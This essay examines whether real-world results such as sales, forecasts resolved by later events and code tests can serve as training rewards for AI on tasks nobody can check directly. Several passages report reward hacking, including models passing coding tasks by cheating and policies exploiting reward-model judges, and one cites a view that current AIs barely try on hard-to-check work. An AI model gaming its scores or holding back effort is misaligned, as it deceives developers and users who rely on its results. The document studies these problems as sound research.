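# Learning from real-world results: whether outcomes can train AI on tasks that nobody can check directly

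## What makes a task checkable, and the argument that the world can do the checking

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains AI models by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers call the score a reward and the model's current way of choosing actions its policy. RL works best where a computer can score an attempt immediately, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody has a similarly quick way to score a business strategy or a research plan.

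Even when nobody can check a task directly, its real-world results may eventually show how well it was done. A business strategy makes or loses money, for example, and a company could record the result and train a model on it. This is the obvious reply to an argument that may seem reassuring: if AI becomes strong only where its work can be scored, it will stay excellent at code and mediocre at strategy, and it cannot become catastrophically dangerous until researchers make progress on tasks that nobody can check.

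### How a score changes a model

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described the training process in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each mathematics problem, the model writes 16 separate solutions. A short program pulls the final answer out of each one and compares it with an answer key, ignoring the reasoning that led there. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. Those 4 solutions score 1 and the other 12 score 0 (leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting). The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of its group:

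advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the text of the right solutions a little more probable and the text of the wrong ones a little less. A penalty term keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

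DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 solutions to 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This differs from the older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it uses an answer key. In the older practice, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the variant that replaces the reward model with a checking function. In that project, a correct answer earned 10 points and anything else earned 0, over roughly 30,000 prompts. Adding the reward model's score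 to the score from the check made the results worse.

DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for mathematics and code for a related reason. Over a long training run, the policy learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good, a failure known as reward hacking. When the company later needed a reward model to teach general helpfulness, it used that model's scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

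A checker is a procedure that scores an attempt soon after it ends. A task is checkable if it has a checker that is reliable and takes few resources to run. Besides answer keys, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests (small programs that test other programs), theorem provers and formal-verification tools as checkers.

### Verifier's law

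The AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from such results in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

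Verifier's law, as Wei calls it, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
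- Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the score can rank solutions to the same problem, rather than only passing or failing them.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have set for it. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because the historical record contains plenty of checkable tasks that AI solved and very few uncheckable ones to compare them with. The record supports the claim that AI comes to solve checkable tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how far AI lags on other tasks or whether the relationship is "proportional".

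Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reaches a similar view in *Verifiability* by comparing AI with earlier computing. He suggests that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write down the steps, and that for AI it is whether someone can verify the result, because then a model can practise. The practice environment, he says, has to be resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). He expects AI to improve first at such tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and more slowly at creative and strategic work, where progress has to come from imitating people or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

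Wei's list leaves out whether a task can be reset, which may matter more than anything on the list when the score comes from real-world results. A program can restore a code repository to its earlier state in seconds, but a company cannot return to where it was before a botched product launch.

The speed of checking, by contrast, has turned out to be partly an engineering problem. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI reported that it had done little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. By June 2026 the Qwen Team, a Chinese group that develops language models, described software engineering tasks in *The Verification Horizon* as a major source of training data, with the tests supplying the reward.

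Making checkers reliable has proved harder. The Qwen Team argues that every checker measures a proxy for what the person wanted, and that training widens the gap between the two. Unit tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they test only a small part of what people want. A language model acting as judge covers more but is easier to exploit. Human experts cover a lot and are hard to fool, but they cost too much to use at scale. Even coding, a favourite example of a checkable task, needed better checks. On three coding benchmarks, the share of tasks that the team's model passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the model's behaviour.

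A checker alone is also not enough. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that RLVR can fail on very simple combinations of steps if the starting model is poor. Intuitively, as in the case of 16 wrong answers, a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its scores.

### Why a task can lack a checker

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes an interview in which he said his largest remaining doubt concerned tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel. These are hard to check for different reasons. A Mars mission takes years, is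 expensive and may kill its crew. The value of a scientific discovery may take a decade to show, and competent readers disagree about whether a novel is good.

The difference between these obstacles matters because the proposed remedy, an outcome signal, helps with only some of them. An outcome signal is a score computed from what happened in the world after an attempt, without inspecting the attempt itself.

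Learning from real-world results helps most when the only difficulty is that the result comes late, as with Wei's diet example, forecasts and most business decisions. The outcome will provide a score, but the trainer has to wait for it.

When checking takes a lot of time or money, real-world results help in some cases but not others. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Sometimes, though, other people judge the output in the course of their own work. The Qwen Team trained coding models on users' reactions to what they received, both in words and in behaviour. These reactions were easy to collect, and the team reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of its own private benchmarks, so the size of the gain deserves some caution. In a clinical trial, producing the result is itself the expensive part, and waiting does not reduce the expense.

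If two marketing directors disagree about whether a product will sell, sales will settle it, but no later event need settle a disagreement between two philosophers about whether an argument is sound. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists ethical deliberation among the tasks with no ground truth to check against. For some tasks that lack a mechanical check, such as medical reasoning, researchers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria against which a model grades the answer. According to the survey, rubrics work consistently better than asking a model for one overall verdict. They may well be useful, but they again rely on a judge that the policy can learn to exploit, and no outcome signal is available to reveal the exploitation.

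The essay *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. It separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks where everyone knows the goal but cannot easily tell whether the work achieved it. Outcomes help only with the second kind, which makes an unclear goal the worse problem. A founder who asks for "a good strategy" may want profit this year, survival over ten years, or a company she would be proud of, and she may not know which until she sees a strategy she dislikes. Profit can be measured from the accounts, but somebody still has to decide that profit was the goal. If that decision is wrong, more data will train the model more thoroughly towards the wrong goal. User feedback helps somewhat, since a complaint gives some information about what the user wanted.

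Finally, checking can be dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives the example of testing whether an advanced AI is safe. Researchers cannot put the AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. An outcome signal exists in principle, but collecting it means accepting the harm.

### The argument in four premises

The case that the world can do the checking rests on four premises:

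1. AI becomes strong at tasks where a procedure can score its attempts.
2. Many tasks without a checker have consequences that someone can measure later.
3. AI developers can collect those consequences in sufficient number and at tolerable cost, and can trace them to the decisions that caused them.
4. The resulting skill covers what a catastrophe would require, or transfers to it.

If all four hold, the lack of a checker is no lasting barrier to catastrophically dangerous AI.

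The results in mathematics and code support the first premise well, though they depend on a capable starting model. Some evidence also comes from tasks that are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one close observer's impression that current AIs barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. *New Frontier of AI*, a talk by the data company Scale AI, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions.

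A task can look uncheckable merely because models are bad at it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes this point about a research-reproduction task, where the earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade.

Premise 2 is the least controversial. Firms already record sales and cancellations, courts publish decisions, and elections have winners. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends RLVR to public events like these and reports better forecasts as a result. The premise is only that many tasks have measurable consequences, so the philosophers' dispute does not refute it.

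The argument depends far more on premise 3. R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million scored attempts, while a firm that launches one product a quarter produces 40 results in a decade. That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because thousands of firms can run at once, a better starting model may need fewer attempts, and a launch yields more information than a single pass or fail. But the gap is a factor of more than 100,000, and forecasting offers limited reassurance. One election result can be used to score any number of forecasts, because an ordinary forecast does not change the result. But a firm can follow only one strategy at a time, so nobody learns how the other 15 would have done.

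Researchers call the tracing in premise 3 credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. In the mathematics example, the algorithm simply gives every word of a solution the same credit and relies on millions of attempts to average out the errors. This approach becomes fragile as tasks grow longer, even when they are done entirely on a computer. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) attributes stalls and collapses in the training of long-running agents to sparse, hard-to-verify rewards, and describes methods that add finer-grained scores along the way. Running a company for a year involves many more decisions than a coding session, and competitors, interest rates and luck also affect the result.

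The fourth premise is about transfer, where skill learned on one kind of task improves performance on another. The Apollo engineers, for example, had no earlier Moon landings to practise on, so they had to draw on skills from other work. No company will knowingly let an AI practise seizing power, so it would have to learn the relevant skills from ordinary work such as selling, negotiating and managing. (Whether a catastrophe would require such skills is a separate question.) Strong transfer would also make the argument depend less on premise 3, since a model could then learn much of what it needs from checkable tasks.

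### The rival claim

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the barrier holds. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, he says, and AI companies lack the material to practise on. He therefore rejects the expectation that AI systems which automate AI research will soon become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. GitHub, the code-sharing site, records how people wrote software, but no comparable archive records how people closed a funding round. Most of what exists is commentary, and learning to run a company from it would be like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games.

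Reed considers two ways around this problem and doubts both. A model could learn more from each example, but that doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Developers could build a simulator, an artificial environment that computes the consequences of actions, but those consequences depend on what buyers and rivals prefer, and they reveal much of that only by acting in a real market. So the practice has to come from deployment, which is slow and expensive. Of the four premises, Reed accepts the first two, thinks the third holds only at the pace of the wider economy, and rejects the strong transfer that would let AI companies avoid the wait.

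Reed's evidence on transfer is suggestive at best. He cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single observed failure. He argues that AI companies would have little reason to pay for this if training on one task carried over generously to others. But they may pay because targeted training is cheaper even when some skill does carry over. Reed also points out that the companies have not demonstrated broad transfer in public, which is fair, though they do not publish everything they know. He warns readers that he makes some of his claims flippantly.

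The harder objection for Reed is that people enter unfamiliar businesses and learn on the job from a handful of experiences, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need little practice beforehand. Reed answers that researchers could not develop such a learning method inside a data centre, because they would not have a varied enough set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one. This answer seems to me the weakest step in his argument.

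Games, scientific datasets and various kinds of software already offer many unfamiliar situations with reliable scores, so the varied problems need not come from the market. A learning method that did well in all of these situations might also do well in a business, but nobody has shown that it would.

Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and does not claim that the barrier is permanent. He expects superintelligence to arrive through deployment, one customer and one industry at a time, with firms that hold records of real work gaining bargaining power along the way. This puts him closer to the four-premise argument than his conclusion suggests, because such deployment would also collect outcome signals. The two positions differ mainly over how long the collecting would take and whether it could happen out of public view.

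## How a later result becomes a training score: the case of forecasting

Researchers have gone further in training AI on real-world results for forecasting than for any other task. Nobody can check today whether a ceasefire by the end of March has a 70% chance, but in April everyone will know whether it happened. Several groups now use such outcomes to train language models, and their experiments directly test whether outcomes can replace a checker.

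### Grounded rewards and the ceiling on human judgement

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument for training on results. It distinguishes human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an AI's proposal before anyone acts on it, from grounded reward, which comes from the environment after the action. A health assistant's grounded reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results, and an agent that tries to slow global warming might be scored on measured carbon dioxide levels.

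People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake they ate tasted good. A chef who rates the recipe only by reading it is prejudging the cake.

Silver and Sutton think prejudgement limits performance. Training on an expert's ratings teaches a model to produce what the expert already recognises as good. If the model finds a better strategy that the expert undervalues, that strategy gets a low score and the model learns to use it less. In their example from the history of physics, a model trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. Scientists got past each way of thinking by running experiments, and imitating their contemporaries would not have been enough.

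They also anticipate the objection that a single measurement, such as profit, poorly represents what a user wants. They propose a reward function that selects and combines measurements to fit the user's stated goal, and that changes when the user reports being dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback would then guide a large amount of learning from measurements. They only sketch this idea and report no experiments with it.

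Silver and Sutton's evidence comes from tasks with excellent checkers. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by practising against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go. These systems are good evidence that practice can take a model beyond human examples, but not that slow real-world results would work as well, since a proof checker gives results immediately and a Go program can play as many games as training requires. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier game-playing agents never progressed from simulation to open-ended problems. They also point out that drug trials cannot finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

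### From a news archive to a score

*Future-as-Label*, the January 2026 paper that extends RLVR to public events, sets out the procedure most clearly:

1. Freeze the information. The developers pick a cutoff date and collect news articles published before it. A language model uses only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about something that later events will settle.
2. Record the forecasts. The model in training reads the frozen news, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. It does this four times for each question.
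3. Wait for resolution, the moment at which the result becomes known. A second model, which can read later news but never sees the forecasts, decides whether the event happened.
4. Compute a score for each forecast from its probability and the result.
5. Update the policy as in mathematics, by comparing each score with the average of its group of four.

The waiting in step 3 can happen before training begins. A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so the model has to forecast anything later, even events that have already happened. Developers can ask a model whose data ends in mid-2024 about the autumn of 2024 and score its answers immediately.

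This shortcut works only for questions that resolve within the gap between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. If the gap is one year, the model can practise on questions that took a month or six months to resolve, but not on five-year forecasts, because none of those has resolved yet.

Replaying the past also risks leaking the answer through the model's memory, the evidence or the wording of the question. *Future-as-Label* uses only events later than the model's knowledge cutoff to guard against remembered answers. It discards any article without a clear publication date to keep answers out of the evidence, and it writes the questions from old news to keep answers out of the wording.

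Leaks are harder to stop when the model searches the web itself, because a page with an old date may include later additions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) passes everything the model finds through three filters. The first blocks prediction markets, where people bet on events, and known copies of them. The second removes search results and individual lines dated after the cutoff. The third is a separate language model that reads what remains and rejects anything that might reveal the outcome. The drawback is that the filters limit what the model can read. In one recorded attempt, on whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran, they rejected both pages the model tried to open.

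### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always answering 0.5 earns exactly 0.25.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages out at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 costs only 0.01 if the event happens but 0.81 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.25. More generally, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average cost is

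q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, which is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

A single result can still favour the wrong forecast. When an event with a 70% probability happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores better than the honest forecast of 0.7. The honest forecast scores best only on average, so training has to rely on many questions. The table compares four forecasts of this event. Its last two columns show each forecast's average advantage, which is how strongly the training algorithm would push the model towards that forecast. The first of these columns uses the plain difference from the group's average score, and the second divides that difference by the group's standard deviation.

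| Forecast | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost | Average advantage | Average advantage after division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

DeepSeek-AI's formula for mathematics includes this division, but here it ruins the incentive to forecast accurately. The four penalties are close together when the event happens and far apart when it doesn't, because the confident forecasts then do so badly. Dividing by the standard deviation puts both cases on the same scale, which shrinks the heavy penalty for a confident miss. As a result, the model gets its strongest push towards 0.9, the worst of the four forecasts.

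In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for questions with several possible answers, extending earlier work on yes-or-no questions. They also trained models with and without the division. The division made the probabilities too extreme, but the models still picked the right outcome about as often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

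*Future-as-Label* leaves out the division but trains on a different strictly proper score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The penalty for a confident wrong forecast has no upper limit under this score, so the developers keep every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999. Mantic, a British forecasting company, tried both the logarithmic score and the Brier score and found that training was more stable with the Brier score, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

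### What training on outcomes achieved

*Future-as-Label* comes from Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training data and so has an interest in the result. However, it has published the data and the trained model. The company trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions about politics, economics and company news. The forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and the questions took a few days to several weeks to resolve.

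Lightning Rod Labs tested the model on later events, using 500 questions generated in the same way and 293 written by people for the forecasting platform Metaculus. It compared the trained model with the untrained one, the median of seven forecasts from the untrained one, and a model about seven times larger. Besides the Brier score, it measured calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. If a model gives each of 100 events an 80% chance and 60 happen, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points, or 0.20.

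| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated | Calibration error, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The improvement is large and extends to questions that the company did not write. Training used only 20,480 scored forecasts, compared with about 5.3 million attempts for R1-Zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen3-32B could already reason at length before this training, but it suggests that a capable starting model can learn something useful from thousands of results.

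But the untrained model barely beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. If one event in five happens, a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual events can always answer 20% and earn a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. *Future-as-Label* doesn't include such a forecaster among its baselines, so part of the gain may come from learning how often events in general happen.

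The company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison, and further training didn't improve it. Answering 18.8% to every question, the share of similar questions whose answer was yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The trained model's forecasts were clearly better than that, but using the general rate alone would have achieved nearly half its score.

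### Learning from events as they happen

All of these models trained on past events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models on events that have not yet happened. Each day the system gathers material from 72 websites and turns it into roughly 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F on a certain date. It keeps 500 of them, spread evenly across subjects. At 20:00 the models search the web and record four forecasts per question. The answers do not exist yet, so they cannot leak to the models. At 20:30 the next day the system looks up the results, calculates Brier scores and updates the models.

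Han and colleagues ran this for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Their charts show accuracy generally rising for all three models, while Brier scores and calibration error fell. The gains carried over to multiple-choice and numerical questions, where some trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

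Over a five-day period, the system discarded 35.65% of the questions because it could not retrieve their answers on time, either because websites published late or because events were postponed. At that rate, eight days supply about 2,600 usable questions, enough for a small model to improve measurably. But discarding the rest skews the sample towards events that stay on schedule, so a model that learns only from these may underestimate how often plans slip. The models could also read the odds on prediction markets, so they may have partly learned to find and repeat the crowd's forecast. The experiment shows that a live training loop works when questions resolve within about a day, but it doesn't show whether one would work with a delay of six months.

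Ye and colleagues got more training data from events that take longer to resolve by asking their model, GLM-4.5-Air, about the same event on several dates. They let it search only the news available by each date and scored every forecast against the eventual result. This turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 training tasks. Training raised the model's accuracy on later events from 41.6% to 50.5% and improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. With only one date per event, the score improved to 0.668. These scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they run higher than the yes-or-no version. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

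### Better evidence or better habits

A model can improve its Brier score by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into better probabilities. Ye and colleagues separated these two effects by swapping evidence between models. Other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with articles the trained model had found than with articles the untrained model had found. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. It kept an advantage of 0.035 with only the question.

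Much of what this model learned, then, was how to assign probabilities better. People find that skill hard to acquire, but it is still some way from the strategic insight that Silver and Sutton hope for.

Afifi and colleagues got similar results. They trained a Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and let it do its own searching. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions left unanswered fell from 21% to almost none. They report that the trained model finished ahead of four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Opus (lower is better). But first place means little here, because always answering 50% scores 0.25, slightly better than every model in the comparison. The test was hard, since Afifi and colleagues deliberately left out questions that the market considered nearly settled, but the market's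 own forecasts scored 0.189.

A score based on the result also measures only the final number, not the reasoning behind it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warns that rewarding a model for a single result can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalises that result. Averaging scores over many questions reduces the effect of luck on how the probabilities are scored, as the table of four forecasts shows. It does less to expose bad reasoning, because bad arguments that regularly end in sensible numbers will still score well.

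Someone still has to judge which questions are worth asking, even when the forecasts need no human judge. *Curating the Future*, which describes a similar method for questions with open-ended answers, reports that training directly on questions generated from daily news made the model worse. The model improved only when trained on carefully selected questions.

### Tournament wins without outcome training

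AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) said that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continually updated test called ForecastBench, found that the best AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI equals the best people.

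Most of the systems behind these wins rely on guided research rather than training on outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical entrant as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Mantic beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup before it had trained any model on forecasting.

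The companies do learn from outcomes, but without changing the model's parameters. They give their systems snapshots of old information, rerun past questions and see which instructions and sources would have produced better forecasts. The developers then use the results to improve the program.

The tournament results are better evidence for transfer, the fourth premise of the argument that the world can do the checking. Mantic believes that the general models behind the best systems were not explicitly trained to forecast, yet with good research tools they now rival experts. This counts against Tom Reed's doubt that much skill carries over from one task to another. But the evidence is limited because forecasting suits language models unusually well. Forecasters work mostly from public text, which these models have read in enormous quantities, whereas Reed's main complaint was that nobody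 has written down how companies are really run.

### Forecasting an event and changing it

Developers can use one result to score any number of forecasts, because a forecast normally doesn't affect the event. A famous forecaster who predicts a bank failure may start a run on the bank, but forecasts made in training stay private. Developers can also use the result to score a new model's forecast years later, as long as the model hasn't already learned the answer.

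An agent sees only the result of the action it took. If an AI prices a product at $30 and the company sells 1,000 units, the company doesn't learn how many it would have sold at $20. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't see what the others would have paid.

Because of this difference, past records are much less useful for scoring decisions than for scoring forecasts. A developer can use a news archive from 2025 to score any forecast about 2025, but can use a company's records from 2025 to score only the decisions the company made. If a new model would have chosen differently, the records don't show how its choice would have turned out. The developer could compare different companies or different months, but then the score would depend on the economy and competitors as well as on the price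 the company set.

One way around this would be to turn a good forecaster into an agent. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could build a world model that predicts the consequences of each possible action, and use it to plan. To choose a price, the agent would make two conditional forecasts, one for sales at $20 and the other for sales at $30. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts quoted there expect gradual improvement, so this weakness may not last. But training on conditional forecasts faces the same shortage of results, because the company will charge only one of the two prices and the forecast for the other will never resolve.

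Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Imagine a company that has cut its prices only when demand was falling, so its records show weak sales after every cut. A model trained on those records would correctly forecast weak sales after the next cut and earn a good Brier score. If it then advised the company never to cut prices, it would be mistaking the effect of falling demand for the effect of the cut. The company can't discover this mistake from its sales results unless someone changes the price for a reason unrelated to demand.

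Some decisions are easy to test. A website can show one price to a random half of its visitors and another price to the rest, and learn within days how both perform. With enough visitors, the results of such decisions are almost as good a source of training scores as the results of forecasts. A company deciding whether to merge with a rival cannot try both options and compare the results.

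## Codebases: quick results and the qualities they do not measure

Software is the most favourable setting for training an agent on the results of its own actions. A change to a program, unlike a change to a company's strategy, is easy to undo, so several copies of an agent can try different changes from the same starting point. Code also meets most of Wei's five conditions for a verifiable task. If learning from results has problems in software, it will probably have worse ones in business.

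But some results of a change take much longer to appear than others. In the table, "production" means software that real customers are using.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compilation and tests | Seconds to minutes | Whether the code runs and gives the right output in the cases somebody wrote down |
| Acceptance by a reviewer or user | Minutes to days | Whether the change does what the person meant and fits the rest of the project |
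| Behaviour in production | Days to weeks | Whether the code copes with heavy use, unexpected input and attackers |
| Ease of maintenance | Months to years | Whether other people can alter the code later without breaking it |

Early signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but later ones come closer to what the software's owner wants. Companies that sell coding assistants use several of these signals. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how often programmers accept suggestions from its assistant, Copilot, and how much of the accepted text they keep. The second figure is stricter, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. For a related feature, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month. It runs each one on prepared test cases, then has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use it in their daily work, and finally tries only the most promising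 candidates on a small share of real requests, so fewer models reach the slower tests.

### Why a cheap check helps twice

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt examined how far agents can get using the fastest signals. In early 2026 he had AI agents work on two projects that would take roughly 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful human work. One resulting program was close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked features. He expected the other to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. He also cites a compiler for the programming language C, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost entirely on its own.

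Greenblatt estimated from such cases that, as of March 2026, public models could complete half of the tasks of this type that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. These tasks were about 20 times as long as those the models could manage on the standard test suite of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long.

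His estimate covers only software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He expected the figure for 90% reliability to be hours or days even at the end of 2026. The agents wrote low-quality code. He spent an hour or two writing guidance for them and had to remind them to keep going, work on the right measures and clean up after themselves. On a research task where good ideas mattered more, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress.

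Greenblatt doesn't name his two projects, so nobody else can check the results, but a public benchmark supports the same conclusion. In *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, though it can read the documentation and run the original. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree still failed one of 2,001 tests. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that AI models perfectly rebuilt 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs at least once. The originals are open source, so the models may have remembered some of the code, although they also succeeded on several programs where there was no sign of this.

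Greenblatt's explanation is that a check that is easy to run helps in two ways. AI companies can use it to score attempts during training, and the agent can use it while it works. The agent writes a set of tests, changes the code, runs the tests, sees what fails and tries again. The MirrorCode benchmark supports this loop with a tool that lets the agent run its code on visible tests at any time. It keeps about 34% of the tests hidden, because otherwise an agent could pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

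A small calculation shows how much the second use can matter. Suppose a project takes 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If tests catch 95% of the mistakes and the agent fixes those, only one step in 2,000 leaves a lasting mistake. The chance of success then rises to about 90%, even though the agent is no better at any single step.

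Greenblatt compares three groups of tasks: those the agent can easily check for itself, those only the trainer can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. His impression, which is not based on a measurement, is that AI performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. This bears directly on whether real-world results can replace a checker.

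A quick check can score an agent's finished attempt and also guide the agent while it works. A result that takes a year to arrive can only score the attempt. An AI trained on a decade of company results would still have to write its next strategy without a test run. It could use its own forecasts instead, but it would miss any flaw that they failed to predict.

A reader of Greenblatt's post offered another explanation for the agents' success on large projects: the work divides into small parts. Someone new to a rebuilding project can pick one failing test, see how the original program behaves, fix that case and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A huge team could finish the project this way even if each person stayed for only a few days and never understood the whole. On this view, the agents have shown that they can do a few days of connected work many times over, and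 the ease of dividing the work explains their success on the longest tasks better than training does.

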